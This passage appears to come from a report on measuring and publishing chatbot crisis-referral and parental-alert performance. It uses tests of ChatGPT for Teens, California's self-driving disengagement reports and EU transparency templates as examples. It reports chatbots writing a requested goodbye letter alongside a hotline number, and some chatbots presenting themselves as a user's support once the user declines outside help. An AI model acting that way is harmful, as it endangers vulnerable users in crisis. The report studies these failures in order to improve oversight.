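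An overall agreement rate can hide this problem because few users are at risk. Two reviewers who each picked 15 of 10,000 users at random would agree on about 99.7% of users but would rarely pick the same person. Agreement among the users whom at least one reviewer considered at risk is more informative. In the example with 100 flagged users, the reviewers agreed on 30 of these 55 users, or 55%.

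More training and clearer definitions can reduce disagreement between reviewers, but some of it reflects real uncertainty about what a person meant. The company should publish precision and recall under both a strict rule and a lenient one. If the two results are far apart, readers will know that the choice of rule matters more than sampling error.

### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026, Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18. Its testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the test, and OpenAI reviewed a draft but had no say over the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*.

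To learn what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was cutting herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, even though every conversation included explicit disclosures. In one, the tester wrote that she needed a plan to end her life.

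Longer tests on two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, did produce alerts.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on each topic |

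Recall in these tests depends on whether it is calculated by prompt or by account. Two alerts for 541 prompts would be a recall of 0.4%, but a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every prompt from the same child. By account, recall would be 100%, because OpenAI alerted the parent in both of the long tests, although one alert took three days. Neither figure is a good estimate. A fair test would have to define in advance when a new disclosure should trigger a new alert.

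Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. That would be a serious flaw, because a teenager who had only ever asked about homework would get little protection the first time she mentioned suicide. The evidence is suggestive, but the accounts also differed in type: the new ones were free, while the one that produced the two later alerts was paid. OpenAI also didn't launch its alerts about eating disorders until September 10, so no earlier conversation on that subject could have triggered one.

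### The dispute over account linking

OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense Media that two accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The company told Marketplace that if the testers hadn't waited long enough, the tests "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed" (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). OpenAI also said a technical issue may have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

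The testers then checked their accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but they stood by their interpretation. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features had fully launched. That doesn't answer the objection, since a feature can be fully launched but not yet active on a particular pair of accounts.

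A conversation in the first three hours shows that families get no alerts during that time, though OpenAI is right that it can't show how well the detector works. Parents had little reason to expect this delay, because an earlier version of OpenAI's help page didn't mention it. The newer version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that it "may take up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent.

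The accounts linked for more than three hours are the best evidence about the detector, and they produced no alerts either. But Common Sense Media's report doesn't give the number of these accounts. If there were 12, zero alerts would be consistent with an alert rate of up to about 22% in such cases. If there were six, the upper limit would be about 39%. Even a 39% alert rate would be poor for disclosures this explicit, so OpenAI's objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it.

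A better test would link every account at least a day in advance. Half of the accounts would have a history of several weeks of homework questions, and the other half several weeks of conversations about distress. Testers would then enter the same crisis script in every account. If only the accounts with conversations about distress produced alerts, that would be strong evidence that an account's history affects whether an alert is sent. OpenAI could also check its logs to see whether it flagged the original conversations and what happened to them next.

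### Missed crisis referrals

The linking dispute doesn't affect the other main finding, about ChatGPT's replies. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch and recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline.

| Subject of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before | Replies naming a hotline, after |
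|---|---|---|
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

Common Sense Media's headline figure, that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted referrals, is based on a broader definition that counts a reply as a success if it names a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical resource. By that standard, ChatGPT gave a referral in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after. If only hotlines count, it missed 77% after the launch. For someone preparing a report under California's law, the most relevant figure is the 77% success rate on suicide and self-harm, because the law doesn't require referrals for depression or psychosis alone.

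The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and probably real, but the new teen settings may not have caused it. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The report also omits how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

Although some results got worse, the share of replies encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound. Measuring only hotline referrals would leave out both findings.

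OpenAI responded to this finding with an activation count, saying that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the period, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). The coverage includes no numbers. The increase may have occurred because more teenagers used ChatGPT once school began. Hotline notices can also appear separately from the model's own replies.

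The count could have risen because the detector got worse. If product A's recall fell from 80% to 70% and its false-positive rate rose from 0.20% to 0.30%, its activations would rise by 27%, to about 4,046, while 150 more at-risk people would not get a hotline number. OpenAI would need to publish recall as well to answer the criticism.

The test also found false alarms. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

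That concern makes it harder to accept the standard proposed by Tom Siegel, who runs the institute. In Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), he said that ChatGPT should give a referral in 100% of warranted cases. That is reasonable for explicit statements of suicidal intent, but near-perfect recall on vague hints would require a much lower threshold. If raising product A's recall to 95% resulted in a 1% false-positive rate, the product would reach 225 more people at risk but also flag about 8,000 more who are not. That trade-off may be acceptable for a banner, but probably not for an alert to a parent.

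### What scripted tests can estimate

A scripted test can show that a failure happens. If an account is ready to send an alert, a single explicit conversation that doesn't trigger one disproves a claim that the system always works. Testers can also send identical prompts to two versions of a product to see which responds better to those prompts.

A test can't measure recall in real use unless its prompts resemble what users write and mix explicit statements and hints in similar proportions. A test made up mostly of explicit statements will give a higher recall than one full of hints, even with the same detector. The testers' accounts were all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers sent hundreds of crisis prompts from some of them over several weeks, which few real teenagers would do.

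Precision transfers even less well from tests to real use. In the referral test, 52% of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, while only 0.15% of users were at risk in the example of products A and B. If product A's detector had the same recall and false-positive rate on the 390 test prompts, it would flag about 161 real cases and probably no harmless ones, so its precision would be over 99%, compared with 38% in real use.

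The 189 prompts that didn't warrant a crisis resource are also far too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.6%. Among a million users, that would mean about 16,000 false alarms, five times product A's activation count.

Outside testers therefore can't determine how often alerts fail, a question Common Sense Media raised before its test. To find out, OpenAI would have to sample its own unflagged conversations.

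### Other tests of crisis referrals

Other recent tests have also found missed referrals. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a summary of published research posted on an app company's website, Moen (2026) describes a health chatbot that showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 (29%) short descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the chatbot's real rate on similar descriptions could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%.

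Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ran a much larger test. It had 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 realistic conversations with a person in crisis, then tried them on 25 models. In about 35% of the conversations, the model recognised the distress but offered no useful resource, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which relays Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026).

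So at most 65% of these conversations could have included a referral, and the true share is lower if the models also failed to recognise some of the crises. This is why a company should measure recognition and referral separately. If the model notices the distress but responds only with sympathy, a better detector won't help, but an automatic banner might.

The models did worse in long conversations, so a test that sends one message at a time could overestimate how well a chatbot protects someone who talks to it for hours. The Scale AI test can't measure false alarms because every conversation in it involved a crisis.

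Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT now consistently direct users to support in obvious crises but often miss less direct signs, such as a request for a story about the user's own death. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had also found improvements with explicit suicide and self-harm content but judged the chatbots unsafe across the full range of mental health conditions.

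Simulated users may still behave differently from real ones. To make them more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns of user requests, according to РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ*. This is a useful compromise because it lets outsiders test situations that actually occur without reading anyone's conversations.

Transluce also found that a chatbot can give a hotline number and carry out a harmful request in the same reply. For example, it might suggest calling a crisis line and then write the goodbye letter the user asked for. A test that checks only for the hotline number would score that reply as a success, and the company would add it to its count of crisis referrals.

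## How publishing the numbers can change behaviour

Publishing an activation count gives a company a reason to change the count, and changing the counting rule is usually easier than changing the product. The best-documented precedent comes from self-driving cars. For more than a decade, California has counted how often test cars leave autonomous mode, an event it calls a *disengagement*. Journalists and campaigners used the counts to rank companies, which the state never intended, and in 2026 the state adopted rules that replace the counts.

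### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have had to report their disengagements every year under rules dating from 2014, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also report the miles their cars drove, so readers can calculate the miles per disengagement. Waymo (2019), Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, about twice the 2017 distance.

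Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* says the rule covered cases in which a driver switched off autonomous mode because the system had failed or safe driving required it. The second condition leaves a lot to judgement. If a test driver takes over near roadworks as a precaution, one company might report it and another might not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that Waymo understood the rule to cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old one as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one.

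Apple switched from a broad reading to a narrow one midway through its first report. The figures below come from the company's letter to the DMV, which AppleInsider summarised in *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*.

| What Apple counted | Period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disengagements | April 2017–June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
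| "Important" disengagements | July–November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

After the switch, Apple reported only disengagements that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, and its rate improved more than 6,000-fold. Most of that improvement must come from the new rule, though the cars may have got better too. The press got a figure for the year that mixed both rules, which led to headlines such as 9to5Mac's *Apple ranks worst in self-driving car disengagements, California DMV data shows*. Apple's early numbers were high, and made it look dangerous, partly because it took the precaution of telling its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities.

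In 2019, Apple reported one disengagement per 118 miles, according to Claims Journal (2020). That is about 100 times better than its mixed figure for 2018, but 17 times worse than its figure for late 2018. Neither comparison is very informative unless Apple used the same threshold in both periods.

Differences in counting also distorted the industry's total. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) cites an earlier study of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of them (92%), and one was almost certainly Apple. The earlier researchers excluded these reports because the two companies had labelled every driver takeover "operator takeover".

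Written explanations didn't solve this problem. The DMV required companies to describe each disengagement but gave them no set categories, and Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. California's chatbot law also asks operators to describe their crisis protocols in writing. The Office of Suicide Prevention will probably receive a lot of boilerplate unless it supplies a template.

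### What the rankings encouraged

The Robot Report ranked companies by their 2020 figures. Waymo came first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and General Motors' Cruise came second with 28,520.34. The counting rules were nowhere near precise enough to justify two decimal places. The DMV has long said that the reports are not meant for comparing companies, which test in different places and conditions. Cruise, for example, did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, where drivers have to intervene more often than on a freeway.

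Waymo's view of the figure changed. In early 2019, it wrote that its lower disengagement rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations, though it added that disengagements in new territory are useful because they reveal problems to fix. A year later, it said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do. Waymo's 2019 rate was better than Cruise's, so poor results alone don't explain the change, but Cruise was catching up fast. Cruise went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second, which it attributed partly to revised testing procedures, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.

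Critics also warned that the rankings would affect how companies test. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". He points out that a company could look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the rate creates an "odd incentive" by putting pressure on test drivers.

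The evidence for these effects is uneven. Apple's letter documents a change in counting. Claims Journal reports that Arizona and Florida became hubs for testing partly because they didn't require disclosure, which supports Smith's concern about location. Urmson's concern about drivers is a plausible prediction rather than a documented case. The lawyer Jim McPherson thought some of the companies' objections were valid and others disingenuous, because the companies weren't explaining their disengagements properly.

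Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the underlying mistake was to treat monitoring data as a test of which system is better. Even if a company records every disengagement accurately, the data may not support a valid comparison, because a disengagement is not the same as unsafe driving, companies drive different distances on different roads, and each decides what to log. The same problems affect comparisons of crisis referrals.

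### What California now counts instead

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 and is phasing in parts of them. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles travelled and more information on collisions.

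Hard braking has the clearest definition. As proposed, it means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can apply this definition the same way at every company. System failures leave more room for interpretation, because someone has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. Companies had lobbied for this narrower category, and the DMV agreed that the old count mostly captured "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

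Waymo reported every contact between its cars and anything else over more than 6.1 million miles of driving. It also simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over, and reported the simulations that ended in a collision. This separates necessary takeovers from cautious ones, although readers have to trust Waymo's simulator. A chatbot company can't do the same, because it can't determine what a particular user would have done without seeing the crisis hotline banner.

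### Gaming the referral count in both directions

Everyone assumed that a low number of disengagements was good. But a chatbot company can present a high number of crisis referrals as a sign that it is diligent, or a low number as a sign that its product is safe or its users are well.

OpenAI has already used a rising number of hotline resources to answer criticism of its teen product. A company that wanted a higher count could lower its detector's threshold. It would also have a legal reason to do so, because a user who never saw a hotline number has a stronger case in court than one who saw an unnecessary banner. There is no public evidence that any company has lowered its threshold to raise its count.

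A company that wanted a lower count could narrow its detector or switch to a kind of help that isn't counted, for example by replacing the banner with a permanent link that every user sees. Apple's letter is the closest precedent, but Apple openly explained its new rule, and the change affected its reports rather than its driving. Content moderation offers only a weak parallel, because Facebook's early measure of how much hate speech its software found before users reported it was easy to game, but that doesn't show that Facebook gamed it.

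The next table uses product A from the previous section, which has one million weekly users, 1,500 of them at risk. The looser and stricter settings are invented.

| | Original detector | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.20% | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| Activations | 3,197 | 11,260 | 1,249 |
| Precision | 38% | 11% | 60% |
| Users at risk, missed | 300 | 225 | 750 |

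The looser detector more than triples the count but reaches only 75 more people at risk. Its owner would probably publish recall, which rose. The owner of the stricter detector would publish precision, which also rose, even though the number of missed users more than doubled. Publishing both measures would reveal the looser detector's loss of precision and the stricter detector's loss of recall.

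### What crisis messages do to users

Showing users too many banners is a bigger problem if unneeded crisis messages do harm. The available evidence on this comes mostly from interviews and surveys, and it concerns people who were in distress.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) examined how people used AI during a mental health crisis. One respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. In total, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the AI. The researchers consider this less desirable than a positive step such as seeking help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

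Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) found generic advice to seek professional help dismissive. A clinician in the same study said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals and scripted referrals can cause psychological harm, which might raise the risk of physical harm. This argument is conceptual and does not report a measured effect.

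These findings are a reason to write better referrals, but they don't show how a banner affects a novelist who triggers it with a fictional scene. None of the studies compared people who received an unneeded message with similar people who didn't. Common Sense Media's concern that teenagers will learn to ignore frequent referrals is therefore still conjecture, though sensible. A company could test it in a threshold trial like the one suggested earlier, by checking whether users who saw more banners became less likely to open the hotline link when they later wrote something explicit.

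There is better evidence that showing people a helpline often isn't enough to make them use it. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 of 74 participants gave the belief that hotlines wouldn't help as a reason for not using one in future. The 25 who had called one gave it an average helpfulness rating of 1.12 out of 5. Google has long shown helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy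 Platform* reports no known published data on whether this changes helpline use.

The chatbot's behaviour after the first referral may matter more. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that current chatbots responded almost identically when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts but very differently once the user declined help. Those that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Newer versions were less persistent in suggesting outside help than older ones.

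All these chatbots would score the same on a count limited to first referrals, and on the count of referral episodes defined earlier, which ignores repeats within 24 hours. A persistent chatbot would score higher on the count of referrals issued, but so would one that pasted the same phone number into every reply. To tell those two apart, someone has to read what each chatbot wrote after the user said no.

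### Headlines and lawsuits

A company that publishes these numbers can attract criticism that a rival that doesn't publish them avoids. When OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, a Windows Central headline described a "staggering mental health crisis" at OpenAI, although any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably has many such users. Rijo criticised OpenAI's count of police referrals for having no baseline, and pointed out that the company alone will decide which findings are "meaningful" enough for its planned safety report. Both points are fair, but he could not have criticised the count if OpenAI had not published it.

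There is less evidence that bad publicity makes companies publish less. OpenAI has promised more reports since those headlines, and Waymo advertised its disengagement rate when the figure was favourable. A company that reports little can also look bad when everyone else has to report. Claims Journal singled out Tesla as a notable absence among the leaders, after it had reported one 12-mile autonomous trip and no disengagements.

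Plaintiffs could use published activation figures in lawsuits against chatbot companies, though this is still conjecture. A family might cite a high referral count as proof that the company knew many users were in danger, or a recall of 60% as proof that it knew it was missing four in ten cases.

People can learn from published error rates that they might have a case before they have hired a lawyer. This weakens the usual argument that staying silent offers a company little protection because a court can order it to hand over its internal records anyway. The legal risk also falls mainly on the most useful figures, because companies publish their error rates voluntarily, probably against their lawyers' advice.

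### Privacy, disclosure and misuse

Counting banners requires hardly any extra monitoring, because the detector already scans the conversations and the software can log each banner. Finding missed cases is much more intrusive, since people have to read conversations that the detector did not flag. Counting by user-year also reduces privacy, because it requires records that span a year.

Users might respond to the published numbers by hiding their distress. Some are already wary of crisis services. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* felt that 988, the US crisis line, had invaded their privacy by checking their location, and 17 of the 74 participants in the ResourceBot study cited not wanting the police involved as a reason to avoid hotlines. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults worried about data privacy when they imagined getting support from an automated texting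 service.

None of this shows that people write less openly because a company counts its interventions. An alert to a parent or a report to the police seems much more likely to deter them than an anonymous total. But if some users did become less open, the activation count would fall, and the company might present that as good news. Companies can reduce the risk of deterring users by sampling no more conversations than they need, removing names before reviewers read them, deleting the samples afterwards and explaining these practices to users in plain language.

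Detailed figures could also show people who want to misuse a product where its detection is weak, though this too is mostly conjecture. The risk is a much better reason for secrecy about filters that block help with violence than about hotline banners, which few people have any reason to evade. It is a poor reason to withhold the overall recall of a crisis detector. For safeguards that people do have reason to evade, a company could publish broad averages, give the details to an auditor in confidence and wait until it has fixed a weakness before describing it.

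### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting required of all companies | Bad publicity only for those that publish | Different counting rules and products designed to escape the law |
| Recall and precision published together | Gaming in either direction | The company may choose who judges the cases |
| Protection for good-faith reports | Fear of lawsuits | A badly written law could shield negligence |
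| Suppression of small numbers | Identification of individuals | Gaps in the data |

Mandatory reporting should work better for chatbots than it did for self-driving cars, because a chatbot company can't move its Californian users the way a car company could move its tests to Arizona. It could still avoid reporting by blocking those users, which would be expensive, or by redesigning its product to fall outside the legal definition. Oregon's narrow definition makes such a redesign fairly easy.

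If all companies have to publish only a count, though, the result will probably be another misleading league table. Requiring recall and precision as well would do the most to prevent gaming, provided that someone independent chooses the sample and checks the judgements. Lin and colleagues describe the same conflict of interest in self-driving research, where the company with the best data also has a stake in the conclusion.

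Legal protection for companies that publish their error rates should be narrow. A law could prevent plaintiffs from using a published error rate as proof of fault, while still letting them obtain the logs of their own case and sue over what happened. The protection should be conditional, like the protection for pilots who report their own mistakes. A company should lose it if it knowingly published false figures, or if it found a serious fault and did nothing about it.

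Suppressing small numbers protects people who might be recognisable in a breakdown by age, state and month. A company might replace any count from 1 to 9 with "fewer than 10". But if it reports 412 referrals in total and 405 to adults, readers can work out that the other seven went to minors. To prevent this, it would have to hide a second figure or merge the groups. Merging several months or neighbouring states is usually better, because readers still get a complete total.

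## Writing and checking a comparable report

A company has to make most of the decisions about a comparable report before the reporting period begins. It can't recover events it never logged, and readers have good reason to distrust a counting rule the company chose after seeing the totals. The steps below are written for crisis referrals but also work for other interventions.

1. Fix the definition. The company writes down what counts as one activation, preferably using the model definition given earlier, and dates the document. It also publishes the list of crisis services it searches for, because adding a hotline to that list can raise the count.
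2. Log every event. Each record needs the time, the detector version, the form of the referral, the product, the language, and the user's location and age group. The log should also keep flags that led to no referral, with the reason.
3. Choose at least two denominators, such as weekly users and messages, and measure them over the same period, products and places as the count. If the count includes voice chats and the message total leaves them out, the rate will be too high.
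4. Sample for errors throughout the period. A sample drawn only in August would miss the school year. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations the detector flagged, since that could influence their judgement.
5. Add outcome data where the law and the users' consent allow it, such as answers to a survey about whether they contacted a crisis service. The company should also publish the share of users who answered.
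6. Record changes on the day they happen, including new thresholds, display rules, countries and age limits.
7. Publish the figures in a machine-readable file with an explanation in plain language. Earlier editions should stay online, with any corrections marked. In its EU reports, OpenAI leaves a field blank if it doesn't apply and enters zero if it applies but nothing happened, which is a good rule to copy.
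8. Have someone outside the company recount the events and review a sample of the judgements.

### The minimum fields

The next table lists the minimum a company should publish. The example is product A, the hypothetical chatbot whose detector flagged 3,197 of its one million weekly users.

| Field | Why readers need it | Product A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Companies may or may not count hotline numbers in the model's own replies | Crisis referrals under the model definition |
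| Deduplication window | Repeated banners can multiply the count | 24 hours for episodes, one week for users |
| Period | Weekly and yearly figures for users are not interchangeable | June 7–13, 2027 |
| Scope | A total for one state looks small next to a worldwide one | All countries and languages, logged-in users only |
| Raw count | Readers can calculate their own rates from it | 5,754 referrals issued, 3,836 referral episodes, 3,197 users |
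| Denominators | A larger product will usually have a higher count | 1 million weekly users (0.32% saw a referral) and 20 million messages (288 referrals per million) |
| Precision | Some flags are false alarms | 38% (35–41%) |
| Recall | The count leaves out missed cases | 80% (about 71–92%) |
| Median time to intervention | Late help may be useless | 2 seconds, and under 10 seconds for 99% of referrals |
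| Detector version | A new detector can change the count by itself | 3.1 all week |
| Changes since the last report | Readers need to know whether two reports are comparable | Two hotlines added to the list |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, assuming reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged users, with extra sampling just below the detector's threshold. The range for recall is still wide, so a rise from 80% to 84% in the next report would be weak evidence of a real improvement. A product with 20,000 weekly users and the same prevalence would have only about 30 users at risk in a week. To report recall, the owner would have to combine data from many weeks or state that it hasn't been measured.

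The time field needs a fine enough unit. OpenAI reports its median times under EU rules in hours, and "0 hours" can mean anything up to 30 minutes, which would hide a serious delay in a suicide alert. The measured time also depends on when the clock starts. If a detector flags only the tenth despairing message and the clock starts at the flag, the measured response time will be two seconds, leaving out the earlier delay. Reviewers can estimate the full delay in their sample by noting the first message they think warranted a referral.

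### When the detector changes in mid-year

Suppose that on July 1 product A's owner replaces version 3.1 of the detector with version 4.0, which raises recall from 80% to 88% and lowers the false-positive rate from 0.20% to 0.12%. In the second half of the year, prevalence also rises from 0.15% to 0.18%. The average weekly count falls 13%, from 3,197 to 2,782, even though more users are at risk and the product reaches more of them.

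The company has to run both the old and new detectors on the same conversations to separate the effect of the new detector from the change among users. It does this in the last week of June for 200,000 randomly chosen users.

| | Version 4.0 flags | Version 4.0 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 flags | 400 | 239 | 639 |
| Version 3.1 does not flag | 104 | 199,257 | 199,361 |
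| Total | 504 | 199,496 | 200,000 |

Version 4.0 flags 504 users and version 3.1 flags 639, a ratio of 0.79. Multiplying the first-half count by this ratio gives 3,197 × 504/639 = 2,522, an estimate of what version 4.0 would have counted. The company repeats the test in October to estimate what version 3.1 would have counted in the second half. Version 3.1 flags 687 users in that test, and version 4.0 flags 556.

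| Average weekly count | January–June | July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 3,197 | 2,782 | −13% |
| Version 3.1 all year | 3,197 | 3,437 (estimated) | +8% |
| Version 4.0 all year | 2,522 (estimated) | 2,782 | +10% |

The company should publish all three rows. The first shows how often the product intervened, and the other two show that the fall came from the detector. Later reports should compare new figures with the restated 2,522 and keep the original 3,197 visible next to it. In its California filing, the company must still give the number of notices it actually issued.

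Using the same users for both versions makes the estimate much more precise. The 95% range for the restated figure is about 2,370 to 2,690, which is below 2,782, so the rise is probably real. With a separate sample of 200,000 users for each version, the range would be about 2,240 to 2,830, which includes 2,782, so the company couldn't tell whether the count had risen.

The ratio also depends on prevalence, which is why it was 0.79 in June and 0.81 in October. A company that measures the ratio once and applies it to several earlier years could introduce a false trend.

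The two versions disagreed about 343 users, and comparing the detectors by reviewing only those users' conversations takes little work. In this example, reviewers would find that version 4.0 caught 39 people at risk whom version 3.1 missed, and missed 15 whom version 3.1 caught. It also avoided 224 of version 3.1's false alarms and raised 65 new ones. The new version therefore has better recall and precision, but its exact recall is still unknown because both versions may miss the same people.

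During the test, users should see the banner if either version flags them, and the company should log which one did. The company has to plan the test before it retires the old detector, because it can't run the new version on old conversations if it has deleted them to protect privacy.

### The EU's harmonised reports

The common template for reports under the EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for chatbot reporting. Companies had to start collecting data for it on July 1, 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Most services report at least once a year and the largest report twice, according to the CADE Project's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*.

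The template has separate sheets for government orders, notices from users, actions the company takes on its own initiative, complaints, automated moderation and human moderators. For content that software removes automatically, companies must give accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how they calculated them. That is more than any of the three US states will require for crisis referrals.

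However, the rules don't define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), points out that a company could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. The company could then raise its accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first harmonised reports from eight large social media platforms, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the error figures that the companies reported:

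| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52% because nearly all posts are harmless, and leaving a harmless post alone counts as correct. Product A's detector also has a high accuracy, 99.77%, because it makes 2,297 mistakes among a million users. A detector that never flagged anyone would make only 1,500 mistakes and score 99.85%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for rare situations, and a chatbot report should leave it out.

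Read literally, YouTube's figures mean that its software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content and nearly every violation in advertisements. YouTube may have calculated recall differently for the two, but Trujillo and colleagues could not establish why the figures differ. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking YouTube against TikTok.

The largest platforms also have to break these figures down by official EU language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. Its country figures were therefore a reasonable substitute, but they aren't comparable with Facebook's.

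Researchers can check the totals in some of these reports against a public EU database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. For actions that companies took on their own initiative under their terms of service, Facebook reported 172 million and the database had 184 million, which is fairly close. YouTube reported about 30 million for user content, but the database had about 170,000. For actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, Snapchat reported 2,961, while the database had over 1.7 million.

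Trujillo and colleagues caution that such gaps don't show which figure is wrong, and that an action missing from both sources would go unnoticed. Some gaps remain under the new template. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. This was still true in the second half of 2025.

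A common template makes reports easier to compare only if companies agree on what each column means. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, an approved way to submit data that doesn't fit the template, and automatic checks before publication. California's Office of Suicide Prevention could adopt all three for its annual counts. Even a simple form that rejected any report that didn't state its counting rule would help.

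### ChatGPT's new duties in the EU

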